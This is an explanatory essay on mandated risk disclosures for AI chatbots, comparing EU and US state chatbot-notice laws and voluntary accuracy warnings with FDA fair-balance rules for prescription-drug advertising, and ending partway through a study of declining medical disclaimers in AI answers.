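# Mandated Risk Disclosures for AI Products, and Whether They Would Work

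## Which risk disclosures AI products carry now

A risk disclosure is a seller's statement about how its product can fail or do harm. For an AI product, it can be a line of small print under a chat window or a long technical report on how a model behaved in safety tests. Companies publish some disclosures by choice and others, called mandated disclosures, because a law requires them. Disclosure requirements differ from rules on what a seller may make or do.

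Suppose a company runs a television ad in which its AI assistant looks at a photograph of a child's rash and tells the parent what to do. If the product were a prescription drug, US law would require the company to present the risks comparably to the benefits, a requirement known as fair balance. Because the product is a chatbot, the company may present only the benefits, provided that the ad does not mislead anyone. The audience for such advertising is large. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a 2026 Pew survey which found that around half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them almost daily.

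A company making a disclosure, a reader understanding it, and that reader then acting differently are three separate events. A law can require the first, and compliance can be checked. The other two depend on the reader, and most of the AI rules in force at the end of 2026 don't try to ensure them.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Disclosures about AI differ in where they appear and whom they address. Five kinds matter here.

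- Risk statements in advertising reach people before they have chosen a product. Their purpose is to correct the impression that a benefit claim leaves when it stands alone.
- On-screen accuracy notices sit next to the answer, where a user decides whether to trust it. They are there to prevent overreliance, which means acting on an AI system's answer when it is wrong.
- Reminders that a chatbot is not human guard against deception. In laws on companion chatbots they have a further purpose, to keep users from becoming emotionally dependent on the software. Whether they do so is in doubt: two researchers quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) argue that users already know what they are talking to.
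- Technical documentation includes model cards, which are structured documents on a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and system cards, the longer safety reports that developers publish with major releases. Some laws now require documentation of this sort. Its readers are mostly intermediaries, people such as corporate buyers, testers and journalists who read on others' behalf.
- Reports to regulators give an agency facts that no single user could collect. From July 2027, for example, companion-chatbot companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office must post the data online.

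A product can carry several of these disclosures while its users still learn very little about its dangers. For example, a reminder that a chatbot is software doesn't cover how often it makes mistakes, on what subjects, or with what consequences.

### Notices the law requires

The widest user-facing duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, and has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides a chatbot, an AI agent or an avatar must design it so that people learn, at the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that people who know this can make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". The company need not give the notice if the fact is obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed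 and observant, though the Commission wants regulators to read that exception narrowly. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. These marks are for detection software, so an ordinary reader will not notice them. Organisations that publish deepfakes must add a label that people can see or hear.

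The European Union changed some of the Act's dates in 2026, in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date for the chatbot notice did not change. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking output, and that grace period is now over. The amendment moved the start of the rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. This delay matters more for risk disclosure than the marking deadline does, because the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that requires instructions describing a system's foreseeable risks. Those instructions go to the businesses that deploy the system, and consumers may never see them.

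California's law is narrower, but its rules for children are stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, some voice assistants and some video-game characters. The company must disclose that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. But it must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are interacting with AI, and at least every three hours of a continuing conversation it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

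SB 243 also requires companies to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This notice comes closer to a warning than the others, but the statute does not require companies to say which minors, or what might happen to them.

California will apparently have no mandatory three-hour reminder for the first half of 2027. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the reminder. The deletion appears to have no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. The general not-human notice and the suitability notice both remain.

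Adam's Law, which takes effect in July, will require companies that admit children to repeat the AI notice "periodically", with no fixed interval, and to word their disclosures so that a child is likely to notice and understand them. By January 2028 they must also test with samples of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. California has thus begun to regulate whether disclosures are understood, which SB 243 did not attempt. It has also stopped relying on disclosure alone. SB 243 required companies to tell a child to take a break after three hours, whereas Adam's Law by default ends a session after one hour and limits use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change the settings. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), published on the day of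 the signing.

New York's legislature acted before California's, passing the country's first chatbot-specific rules as part of the 2025 state budget. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies the bill as S-3008C. The rules took effect in November 2025 and apply to AI companions, protecting adults as well as children. Operators must tell users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human, and must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

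| Law | What the company must tell users | How often | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | At the start of the first interaction | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 243, all users | That the chatbot is not human, if they would otherwise be misled; that it may not suit some minors | No set interval | In force since 1 January 2026 |
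| California SB 243, known minors | That the chatbot is AI and not human; to take a break | Reminder at least every three hours | In force; apparently ends on 1 January 2027 |
| California Adam's Law, children | That the chatbot is AI, in language suited to a child | Periodically during long sessions | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| New York companion law | That they are not communicating with a human | At least every three hours | In force since November 2025 |

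Other states have followed. JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which governors had signed by the end of July. Many of the bills borrow from SB 243, and most share these provisions: regular notices that the chatbot is not human, crisis protocols, and a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals. Congress had enacted nothing comparable by that summer, though the House had passed one bill, the KIDS Act, which included a reminder for minors to take a break after three hours.

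### Notices companies choose to show

None of the chatbot duties above concerns accuracy. New York's legislature passed a bill to require an accuracy warning on generative AI, but the governor vetoed it. The warnings most users know are therefore voluntary. ChatGPT has long shown a line beneath the text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have carried similar lines. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, has gone further and told them to treat what a character says as fiction.

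ChatGPT shows the same generic warning under a pasta recipe as under a drug dose, so the warning doesn't help users tell which one to check. A targeted warning would specify where, how or why the system is likely to mislead, for instance that it often invents legal citations. Companies have a reason to prefer generic warnings, which cost nothing to maintain and don't require them to admit any particular flaw. Because no law fixes the wording, a company can shorten, move or drop the warning in its next redesign.

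Other cautions appear only in the terms of service, which users accept at sign-up, and these tend to be blunter than the ones on screen. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms told users not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", or as a substitute for professional advice. Microsoft launched Copilot in 2023 as "your everyday AI companion", while its consumer terms described the assistant as "for entertainment purposes only". Such terms protect the company if a user sues over a bad answer. They barely work as warnings, because the person who needs the caution saw it months earlier in the middle of a contract, if at all. A business that builds its product on another company's model can also put its cautions only in its terms and show none on screen.

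### Deception law and the missing duty of balance

The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US consumer-protection statute, prohibits deceptive commercial practices, including in AI advertising, and state laws do the same. A misrepresentation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A company can therefore break the law by advertising its assistant as reliable on medical questions while leaving out test results that show otherwise. The European Union has similar prohibitions on misleading claims and omissions.

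DoNotPay sold its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. Under the final order in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to write to past subscribers about the limits of its legal features, so this government-ordered risk disclosure reached them only after they had paid for the service. Florida's attorney general made a broader claim in June 2026, suing OpenAI and alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT leads average consumers to believe the product has clinical expertise and accuracy.

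In a deception case, a regulator must show that a particular advertisement misleads. Fair balance requires any advertisement that claims a benefit to state the risks as well, even if the claim is true. The rash advertisement could be entirely accurate, showing a real answer to a real photograph, and so satisfy deception law but still fail fair balance.

No AI law in the European Union or the United States appears to impose the second standard on AI products in general. Article 50 has nothing on advertising a product's risks. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's survey from January, covers state statutes that require companies to disclose that a bot used in commerce is a bot. The survey found one US law aimed specifically at AI-generated content in advertisements, a New York statute that requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic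 performers", meaning computer-generated figures that pass for human actors. That rule concerns how a company made the advertisement, whatever the product. Balance is also absent from the provisions that JCOTS found common to the 2026 chatbot bills. In Congress, the proposed CHATBOT Act would forbid advertising that implies a chatbot holds a professional licence, but that provision would not require advertisers to disclose any risks.

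These surveys cover only the United States, so they do not rule out a balance requirement in another country. An AI product can also fall under older rules because of what it does. US law already requires advertisements for medical devices that regulators classify as "restricted" to include relevant warnings and side effects, and software in that category would have to comply. General-purpose assistants are not in that category, even when people use them for medical advice.

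### Four positions on what to require

People who have considered this gap fall into four camps. Supporters of balanced disclosure would require a company that advertises an AI product's benefits to state the product's main risks with similar prominence. Supporters of expert disclosure would put the details in technical documents, because testers, buyers and journalists can use information that most consumers will never read. Advocates of conduct regulation would rather have rules on how companies design and test their products, and liability when those products cause harm. Opponents of compelled speech, which is speech the government orders a private party to make, argue that the US Constitution leaves officials little room to dictate a company's warnings about its own product.

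## How drug-advertising law sets risks against benefits

Fair balance comes from a regulation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. The FDA wrote the first version in 1963, when drug companies advertised mainly to doctors. The same rules now govern direct-to-consumer advertising, which promotes prescription drugs to the public. The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that allow it, and US spending on it exceeds $10 billion a year, according to Axios' *Drug ads face new scrutiny at FDA and on Hill* (2026).

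### What the regulation requires

The FDA's *21 CFR Part 202* applies to advertisements that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor places in newspapers, magazines and medical journals, on radio and television, or over the telephone. The FDA also applies it to online advertisements. If an advertisement breaks the rules, the company's stock of the drug becomes "misbranded" and illegal to sell.

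What a company must disclose depends on what its advertisement claims. An advertisement that names a drug and says what it treats must meet all the requirements described below. A reminder advertisement gives the drug's name and perhaps its price but makes no claim about its use, so it needs no risk information. Companies may not run reminders for a drug with a boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on a label, unless the only purpose is to give the price. A help-seeking advertisement describes a condition and suggests seeing a doctor, but names no drug. The FDA (2024) treats these as a separate category in its training slides, and the regulation does not cover them because they promote no particular drug.

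Fair balance depends on how an advertisement's risk information compares with its claims. An advertisement fails if it presents the drug's effectiveness in more scope, depth or detail than the statute requires and does not balance this with a summary of true information about side effects and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take the drug). It complies if its risk information is "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims. A company that claims little can therefore disclose risks briefly, but it must add risk information with each further claim. The regulation sets no minimum number of words or seconds for risk information.

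A drug advertisement must name specific risks. A company can't write "blood disorders" in place of three named conditions unless the approved label already does so. An advertisement aimed at older patients should properly emphasize the side effects that matter most for them. A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be too general to meet this standard.

Under fair balance, the risk information should also be about as noticeable and readable as the benefit claims, taking account of type size, layout, contrast, headlines and white space. Under the regulation, an advertisement that falls short of this "may" be misleading, which leaves the FDA to judge each case. A company also can't correct a misleading claim in one part of an advertisement with a true statement in another.

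Besides fair balance, a product advertisement needs a "brief summary" of the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. The summary must include each specific risk on the approved label that bears on the advertised use. Despite its name, it fills several pages for many drugs, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). In a magazine, it is the dense text that follows the picture.

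Several pages of text won't fit into a television commercial, so the regulation treats broadcasting differently. Every radio or television advertisement that makes claims must contain a major statement, which gives the drug's most important risks. The company must also either broadcast the brief summary or make "adequate provision" for people to get the full label elsewhere. Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025) explains that FDA guidance from 1999 accepts a combination of a toll-free number, a website, a print advertisement running at the same time, and a line telling viewers that doctors and pharmacists have more information.

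### A sixty-second example

Tulvexa is an invented drug, a tablet for adults with moderate to severe eczema. Its label carries a boxed warning about serious infections and an instruction not to take it during pregnancy. The label also lists liver damage, headache, nausea and about thirty rarer effects. The company makes this television advertisement.

| Seconds | What viewers see and hear | What the rules require |
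|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | A woman in long sleeves watches her friends swim. She explains that eczema has kept her out of the water. | No risk information yet. If the advertisement ended here with "talk to your doctor", it would be a help-seeking advertisement. |
| 8–25 | The narrator names Tulvexa and the condition it treats, adding that 4 in 10 trial patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. | Naming the drug and its use triggers the full set of duties. The use must match the approved label, and the claim needs substantial evidence. The generic name must accompany the brand name. |
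| 25–48 | The narrator lists serious infections, the pregnancy warning, liver damage and the commonest side effects. The same words appear on screen over a still background. | This is the major statement. It must be in everyday language, as easy to hear as the rest, in legible text at the same time, with nothing likely to interfere. |
| 48–54 | The screen shows a website, a toll-free number and the name of a magazine. The narrator suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist. | This is adequate provision. Without it, the narrator would have to give the brief summary. |
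| 54–60 | The woman, her skin now clear, dives into the pool. | Fair balance applies to the whole advertisement, so the picture counts as a claim. It must not suggest that Tulvexa clears everyone's skin. |

The major statement takes up more than a third of the advertisement and still omits the thirty rarer effects. A narrator speaking 150 words a minute would need ten minutes to read a 1,500-word brief summary aloud.

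The company didn't have to give the trial result as a number, and it gave no numbers for the risks, which is normal. The consumer group Public Citizen cites a 2018 study of 97 drug advertisements, in which none gave numbers for the risks and about a quarter gave them for the benefits. An advertisement can meet the legal requirement for fair balance without telling viewers whether a serious infection strikes one patient in ten or one in ten thousand.

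The FDA would probably not have seen the Tulvexa advertisement before viewers did. Companies can ask for comments in advance, but most submit an advertisement when it first runs. If the FDA then objects, it usually sends a letter asking the company to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* lists stronger options, including fines, seizure of the product, criminal prosecution and withdrawal of the drug's approval.

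Online banners have to meet the same standard in far less space. A Tulvexa banner that promised "clearer skin in 16 weeks" would have to include risk information in proportion to that claim. In draft guidance from 2014, the FDA advised companies to put a drug's most serious risks in the same short message as the benefit, with a link to the rest, and to reconsider the format if both would not fit. A banner that shows only a drug's name counts as a reminder ad and needs no risk information, but Tulvexa cannot use reminder ads because it has a boxed warning.

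The FDA has not updated the draft since, and Public Citizen complains that the draft doesn't explain how the rules apply to TikTok videos or direct messages. The FDA's advertising office sent 40 warning letters between 2017 and 2023, seven of which concerned sponsored social media posts. These figures measure enforcement, not the share of online advertisements that comply.

### How television opened to drug advertising

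Congress gave the FDA authority over prescription-drug advertising in 1962. The statute required each advertisement to include a true, brief summary of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. In 1969 the FDA added rules for radio and television, including the major statement and adequate provision requirements.

These rules assumed a professional audience. When companies began advertising to the public in the early 1980s, the FDA decided that the same requirements applied. But it had not explained how a company could make adequate provision for millions of viewers, and the alternative was to read out the brief summary. Television drug advertisements therefore stayed rare.

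The FDA removed the obstacle in 1997 with draft guidance, finalized in 1999, on what would count as adequate provision. The regulation did not change, but companies now knew they could satisfy it with a website, a telephone number and a few other pointers. Public Citizen puts annual spending on direct-to-consumer advertising at about $150 million in 1993, $1.3 billion in 1998 and $8 billion in 2024. Companies spent $6.58 billion in 2020, $4.58 billion of it on television, according to FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023).

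Viewers now heard the main risks in every such advertisement, but companies could have them read quickly over cheerful pictures. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring advertisements to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner," and told the FDA to define the phrase. The requirement took effect in 2008, before the FDA had defined it. The FDA proposed standards in 2010 but did not finish them until November 2023, a delay that it attributed largely to emergencies such as Ebola and COVID-19. All 97 advertisements in the 2018 study showed distracting visuals, such as dancing or frequent scene changes, while the narrator read the risks.

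Companies have had to comply with the 2023 rule since 20 November 2024. It sets five standards for the major statement:

- The language must be easy for consumers to understand.
- The volume, articulation and pace must make it at least as easy to follow as the rest of the soundtrack.
- On television, the key phrases or a full transcript must appear on screen while the narrator speaks.
- The size, style, contrast and position of that text must make it easy to read.
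- No sound or image may be likely to interfere with comprehension.

An FDA experiment supported the on-screen text but did not find that upbeat pictures reduced understanding. The agency relied on other research into attention to support the ban on interference.

The FDA turned down some stricter ideas. One commenter wanted to keep the major statement out of the middle of an advertisement, where benefit claims surround it, but the agency preferred to judge its position case by case. Another proposed testing each advertisement on its intended audience against a numerical standard of comprehension. The rule is meant to help viewers understand a drug's risks, but it regulates how those risks are presented and does not require companies to measure whether viewers understand them.

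In the FDA's main estimate, compliance costs drug companies about $31 million a year, less than 0.5% of what they spent on direct-to-consumer advertising in 2020.

### The enforcement campaign of 2025 and 2026

Better standards made little difference to companies that expected no one to enforce them. The FDA sent more than 130 enforcement letters a year over drug promotion in the late 1990s but only three in 2023, according to a fact sheet from its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

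The Trump administration reversed this on 9 September 2025. Trump argued in *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2025) that drug advertisements can mislead people about risks and benefits and favour expensive drugs over cheaper generics. The same day, the FDA said it was sending companies thousands of letters telling them to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters over specific advertisements. It had published more than 70 of those by the time National Law Review's *Prescription for Change* (2025) appeared a week later. The pace held up afterwards, and Latham & Watkins counted more than 40 "untitled letters", the FDA's milder form of violation notice, across 2025 and the first half of 2026, compared with five in 2024.

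The 2026 letters focus increasingly on an advertisement's "net impression", the FDA's term for the message that words, pictures, music and layout convey together, according to Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print*. The regulation has long applied to the entire advertisement, but judging the overall impression makes compliance harder to verify with a checklist. The makers of Tulvexa could meet all five standards for the major statement and still get a letter about the dive into the pool. In 2023 the FDA also refused to let a company make up for a poor major statement with good risk information elsewhere in the advertisement.

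In April 2026 the FDA also asked Congress for new powers as part of its 2027 budget request. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FDA pushes for broader powers to curb misleading direct-to-consumer drug advertising* reports that the proposed amendment would treat a drug as misbranded if an advertisement to consumers "lacks fair balance and creates a misleading impression" about matters such as the drug's approval, approved uses or benefits. The phrase "fair balance" currently appears in the FDA's regulation but not in the statute's advertising provision, so the change would strengthen the agency's position in court.

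The request is not binding. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FDA’s Legislative Request on Rx and Compounded Drug Advertising* notes that congressional appropriators rejected many of the same budget changes a year earlier, and predicts that new advertising legislation would be difficult to pass without broad bipartisan support. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation urged Congress to refuse the new misbranding power, arguing that it would restrict truthful advertising of rigorously tested products.

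### The plan to end adequate provision

The largest change would come from "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", a rule that the FDA listed in its regulatory agenda in July 2026. It would delete adequate provision, so broadcast advertisements would have to contain the brief summary themselves. The FDA scheduled the proposal for December 2026 but had apparently not published it by the first days of that month. Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, points out that the agency does not always keep to such dates. Publication would only open a comment period, typically of 60 to 90 days, so the present rules will apply until at least well into 2027.

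HHS argues that adequate provision is a loophole, created in 1997, that lets companies hide safety information where few viewers will look, and its press release objects that companies "merely footnote vital information" (HHS, 2025). In the Tulvexa example, a viewer with a condition that makes one of the thirty rarer effects dangerous would hear nothing about it, and she would have no particular reason to visit a website to find out. HHS adds that the missing statements are factual, that the law already requires companies to communicate them, and that advertisers would keep the rights they had before 1997.

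The history in this argument is wrong. Adequate provision dates from 1969, and the 1997 guidance explained how to satisfy it. Levy, Koblitz and Wasserstein (2025), in *HPM Fact Sheet*, made this correction two days after the announcement. Levy also told Regulatory Focus that people were confusing adequate provision with the major statement, the part that provides fair balance (*FDA cracks down on drug ads, promises to end adequate provision 'loophole'*). The confusion matters because viewers already hear the most serious risks, and adequate provision moves only the rest of the list elsewhere.

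The department's evidence also doesn't fully support its remedy. It cites research in which exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised low-risk patients' odds of starting the drugs by 16% to 22%, and a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 10% more direct-to-consumer advertising is associated with 1% to 2.3% more drug spending. These findings concern the amount of advertising and don't compare advertisements that carry full risk information with those that carry only a major statement, so they are better evidence for having fewer drug advertisements than for making each one longer.

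Critics believe that the real aim is fewer advertisements. Zywicki (2026) makes this charge in the title of *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. Jason Cober, who spent 18 years as a project manager in the FDA's drug-promotion office, told Eglovitch that most companies could not fit the brief summary into 30, 60 or even 90 seconds, and that longer slots would cost too much. HHS lends this some support by acknowledging that broadcast drug advertisements were rare before 1997 because of the time it took to read the safety information. Returning to the earlier rules would probably make them rare again.

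The critics also object that a longer list would leave viewers knowing less. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, quote FDA advice from more than a decade ago that a consumer summary "should focus on the most important risk information rather than an exhaustive list". The FDA was writing about print, but its advice seems to apply even more strongly to television, where viewers can't slow down or go back as readers can. Experiments have tested how much viewers take in from different versions.

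Many of these critics advise drug companies, which stand to lose a major sales channel. Still, their point about airtime is hard to dispute if the FDA requires the same summary in broadcast advertisements as in print. If the agency instead writes a shorter version for broadcast, the advertisements could survive, but viewers would not get the full disclosure the government has promised. Covington expects the summary requirement to extend to social media advertisements, while Latham & Watkins considers that unclear. The FDA expects the rule to cost more than $100 million a year. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer whose firm advises drug companies, told Eglovitch to expect legal challenges if the agency goes ahead, partly on free-speech grounds.

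### The argument that disclosure cannot cure the harm

Public Citizen agrees with the government that drug advertising does harm, but thinks longer warnings are the wrong remedy. In July 2026 it petitioned the FDA to ban direct-to-consumer advertising of prescription drugs. Its central claim is that even perfect enforcement of the disclosure rules would fail, because the harms are "inherent in the advertising itself".

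According to the petition, companies pay for advertisements to create demand. They do this largely through stories and pictures, which a list of side effects doesn't contradict. Content analyses found positive emotional appeals in about 94% of prime-time drug advertisements in both 2004 and 2016. Viewers then ask their doctors for the drug, and many doctors prescribe it. In a randomised trial published in 2005, actors visited doctors and described the symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. Some asked for an advertised antidepressant by name, some asked for any drug that might help, and some asked for nothing. Those who made either request were significantly more likely to leave with a prescription.

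The trial shows that requests change what doctors do, which is an essential step in the argument. The extra prescriptions were not necessarily all mistakes, because antidepressants are a standard treatment for major depression, though their use for adjustment disorder is more doubtful. The trial started from the request, so it did not test whether a better risk statement would have stopped viewers from asking.

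Another argument in the petition is harder for supporters of fair balance to answer. Fair balance sets a drug's risks against its own benefits and leaves out the alternatives, so an advertisement can meet the standard even if the drug is expensive and works no better than a cheap one. Advertising for such drugs appears to be common. For the 73 most heavily advertised drugs between 2015 and 2021, about 71% of television advertising spending went on products with low added benefit. Regulators could change the rules to require companies to mention alternatives.

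The petition also argues that enforcement comes too late. An advertisement may run for months before the FDA objects, and the company usually then withdraws or edits it without being fined. A ban would be simpler to enforce. Canada comes close to one, allowing reminder advertisements but no claims about what a prescription drug does, while the European Union and the United Kingdom forbid advertising these drugs to the public. Public Citizen argues that the US Constitution would permit a ban.

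### What the drug rules take for granted

All sides in this dispute are arguing about drugs that a regulator has already reviewed. Before a company can advertise Tulvexa, the FDA must review its trials and approve it for a stated use, and the company may promote it only for that use. The FDA has therefore already decided that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks, so disclosure only needs to keep the advertisement from misrepresenting those conclusions.

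The approval also produces a label. Under the advertising rules, the label determines which risks the brief summary must include, how specifically it must describe them and which claims go too far. An FDA reviewer who doubts an advertisement can compare it with the label, which the agency has already accepted. The comparison works because every Tulvexa tablet of a given strength contains the same substance, and the company can't change it without going back to the FDA.

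Labels can still be wrong or incomplete. Public Citizen cites a study of new drugs approved between 2015 and 2017, which found that the median approval rested on trials with 467 participants, too few to reveal rare harms. The painkiller Vioxx was launched in 1999 and heavily advertised, and doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients before its maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart risks. If the FDA learns that a drug may cause deaths or serious damage and the company fails to publicise this adequately to doctors, the agency can require advance approval of every further advertisement. Ordinarily, though, an advertisement can be only as accurate about risk as the drug's label. AI assistants have no such label, and people disagree about whether anyone could write one.

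Finally, a viewer who wants Tulvexa has to persuade a doctor or another licensed prescriber, who knows the full label. Patients make other decisions themselves, such as whether to book an appointment, fill a prescription or keep taking a drug, and the FDA justifies fair balance partly by those decisions. A 2020 review cited in the petition found that doctors agreed to between 39% and 77% of requests for specific drugs, although they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate. The safeguard is therefore imperfect, but doctors still turned down between 23% and 61% of requests. By contrast, a parent who shows a chatbot a photograph of a child's rash can follow its advice straight away, without anyone's approval.

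## The case for requiring balanced risk information from AI companies

AI assistants have no approved label and no prescriber, so supporters of balanced disclosure want companies to tell people the risks while selling them the product. They make four independent arguments for this.

### Sellers know more than buyers

A company that sells a chatbot has tested it, receives complaints about it and can study very large numbers of conversations. A customer has only her own conversations to judge it by, and she often can't spot a wrong answer because people tend to ask about things they don't know.

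Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gave this imbalance as a reason for issuing its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* in July 2026. The guidelines say that companies scatter the facts about a chatbot's limits across terms of service, privacy policies and technical documents, which consumers rarely read and can't easily compare. IMDA cites a reported case from 2025 in which a man replaced table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital.

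Experts can be just as uninformed. In *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023), the legal scholar Sara Gerke imagines a Black patient whose dermatologist checks her moles with a new AI tool. The tool misses an early melanoma because its developer trained it mainly on pictures of white skin. The label doesn't mention the training data. The developer could have supplied that fact cheaply, and the dermatologist would have known how to use it.

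The argument is weaker where the company doesn't know the failure rate either. Ruani (2025), in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, objects that chatbots reached the public with "no mandatory safety trials" and no agreed tests for preventing harm. Few rules require companies to measure how well chatbots counsel particular groups, such as adolescents or people with severe mental illness, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). A duty to disclose an error rate that nobody has measured achieves nothing unless the law also requires companies to measure it.

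Drug regulation requires balanced risk information. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's most valuable contribution may be the knowledge that its approval process forces companies to produce. AI companies don't have to go through a similar process, so a law that required them to disclose risks but not to test for them would copy only the last step of the drug system.

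### Advertising that shows only benefits

A viewer who sees an AI assistant identify a child's rash in an advertisement will probably assume that it usually identifies rashes correctly. If it doesn't, the advertisement has misled her, even though the answer on screen was real. On this argument, advertising a benefit already affects what people believe about the risk, so a company can't claim that its silence about the risk is neutral.

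US regulators accept part of this. In a post summarised in Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check*, the Federal Trade Commission told companies to support their AI claims and disclose material limitations. Scrutiny has also had some effect. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung revised or withdrew AI marketing claims in the year to August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*. But the concern in those cases was that companies had overstated what a feature could do or how soon it would arrive, not that they had left out risks.

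The argument seems most persuasive for companion chatbots, where the company is selling a relationship. Their advertisements often suggest that the software feels emotions and returns a user's empathy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* proposes requiring companies to tell users that it does neither. Someone who believes the advertisement could make serious decisions based on it.

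Most advertising leaves out risks, and people don't expect car commercials to include crash statistics, so supporters need a reason to treat AI differently. The best one is probably that drivers already know roughly how cars hurt people, while chatbot users may know that the software makes mistakes but not which of its confident-sounding answers are wrong.

### A right to know beforehand

Some supporters of mandatory disclosure think AI companies should have to explain risks to their users, just as a surgeon must explain the risks of an operation even to a patient who has already decided to have it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* argues that Americans need "warnings before harm, not after". It cites cigarettes and opioids, which hurt families before the companies faced consequences.

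This argument doesn't depend on what people do with the information. An experiment showing that users ignore warnings would count heavily against a warning meant to prevent accidents, but it wouldn't show that users had no right to the warning. People do need to understand the information, so a line buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

The right to know gives little guidance on which risks to mention, since every product has some. It could also protect companies. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people use AI, criticising companies that remove warnings and leave users to judge medical answers for themselves: "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice." The same complaint applies when a company uses a warning as an excuse.

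### Why supporters distrust voluntary warnings

If one assistant begins every medical answer by stating that it isn't a doctor and its rival doesn't, some users will find the rival more helpful and switch. Each company then gains by dropping its warning, even if it would happily keep it as long as everyone else did. A legal requirement keeps cautious companies from losing users to rivals that omit the warning. Pataranutaporn suspects that something like this has happened, and told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the tools more.

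The main evidence comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025). They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a plain question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Between February and April 2025 they sent every item to each model three times. The text models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They were released between 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 2025 (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3).

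For the medical questions, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 produced none. For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

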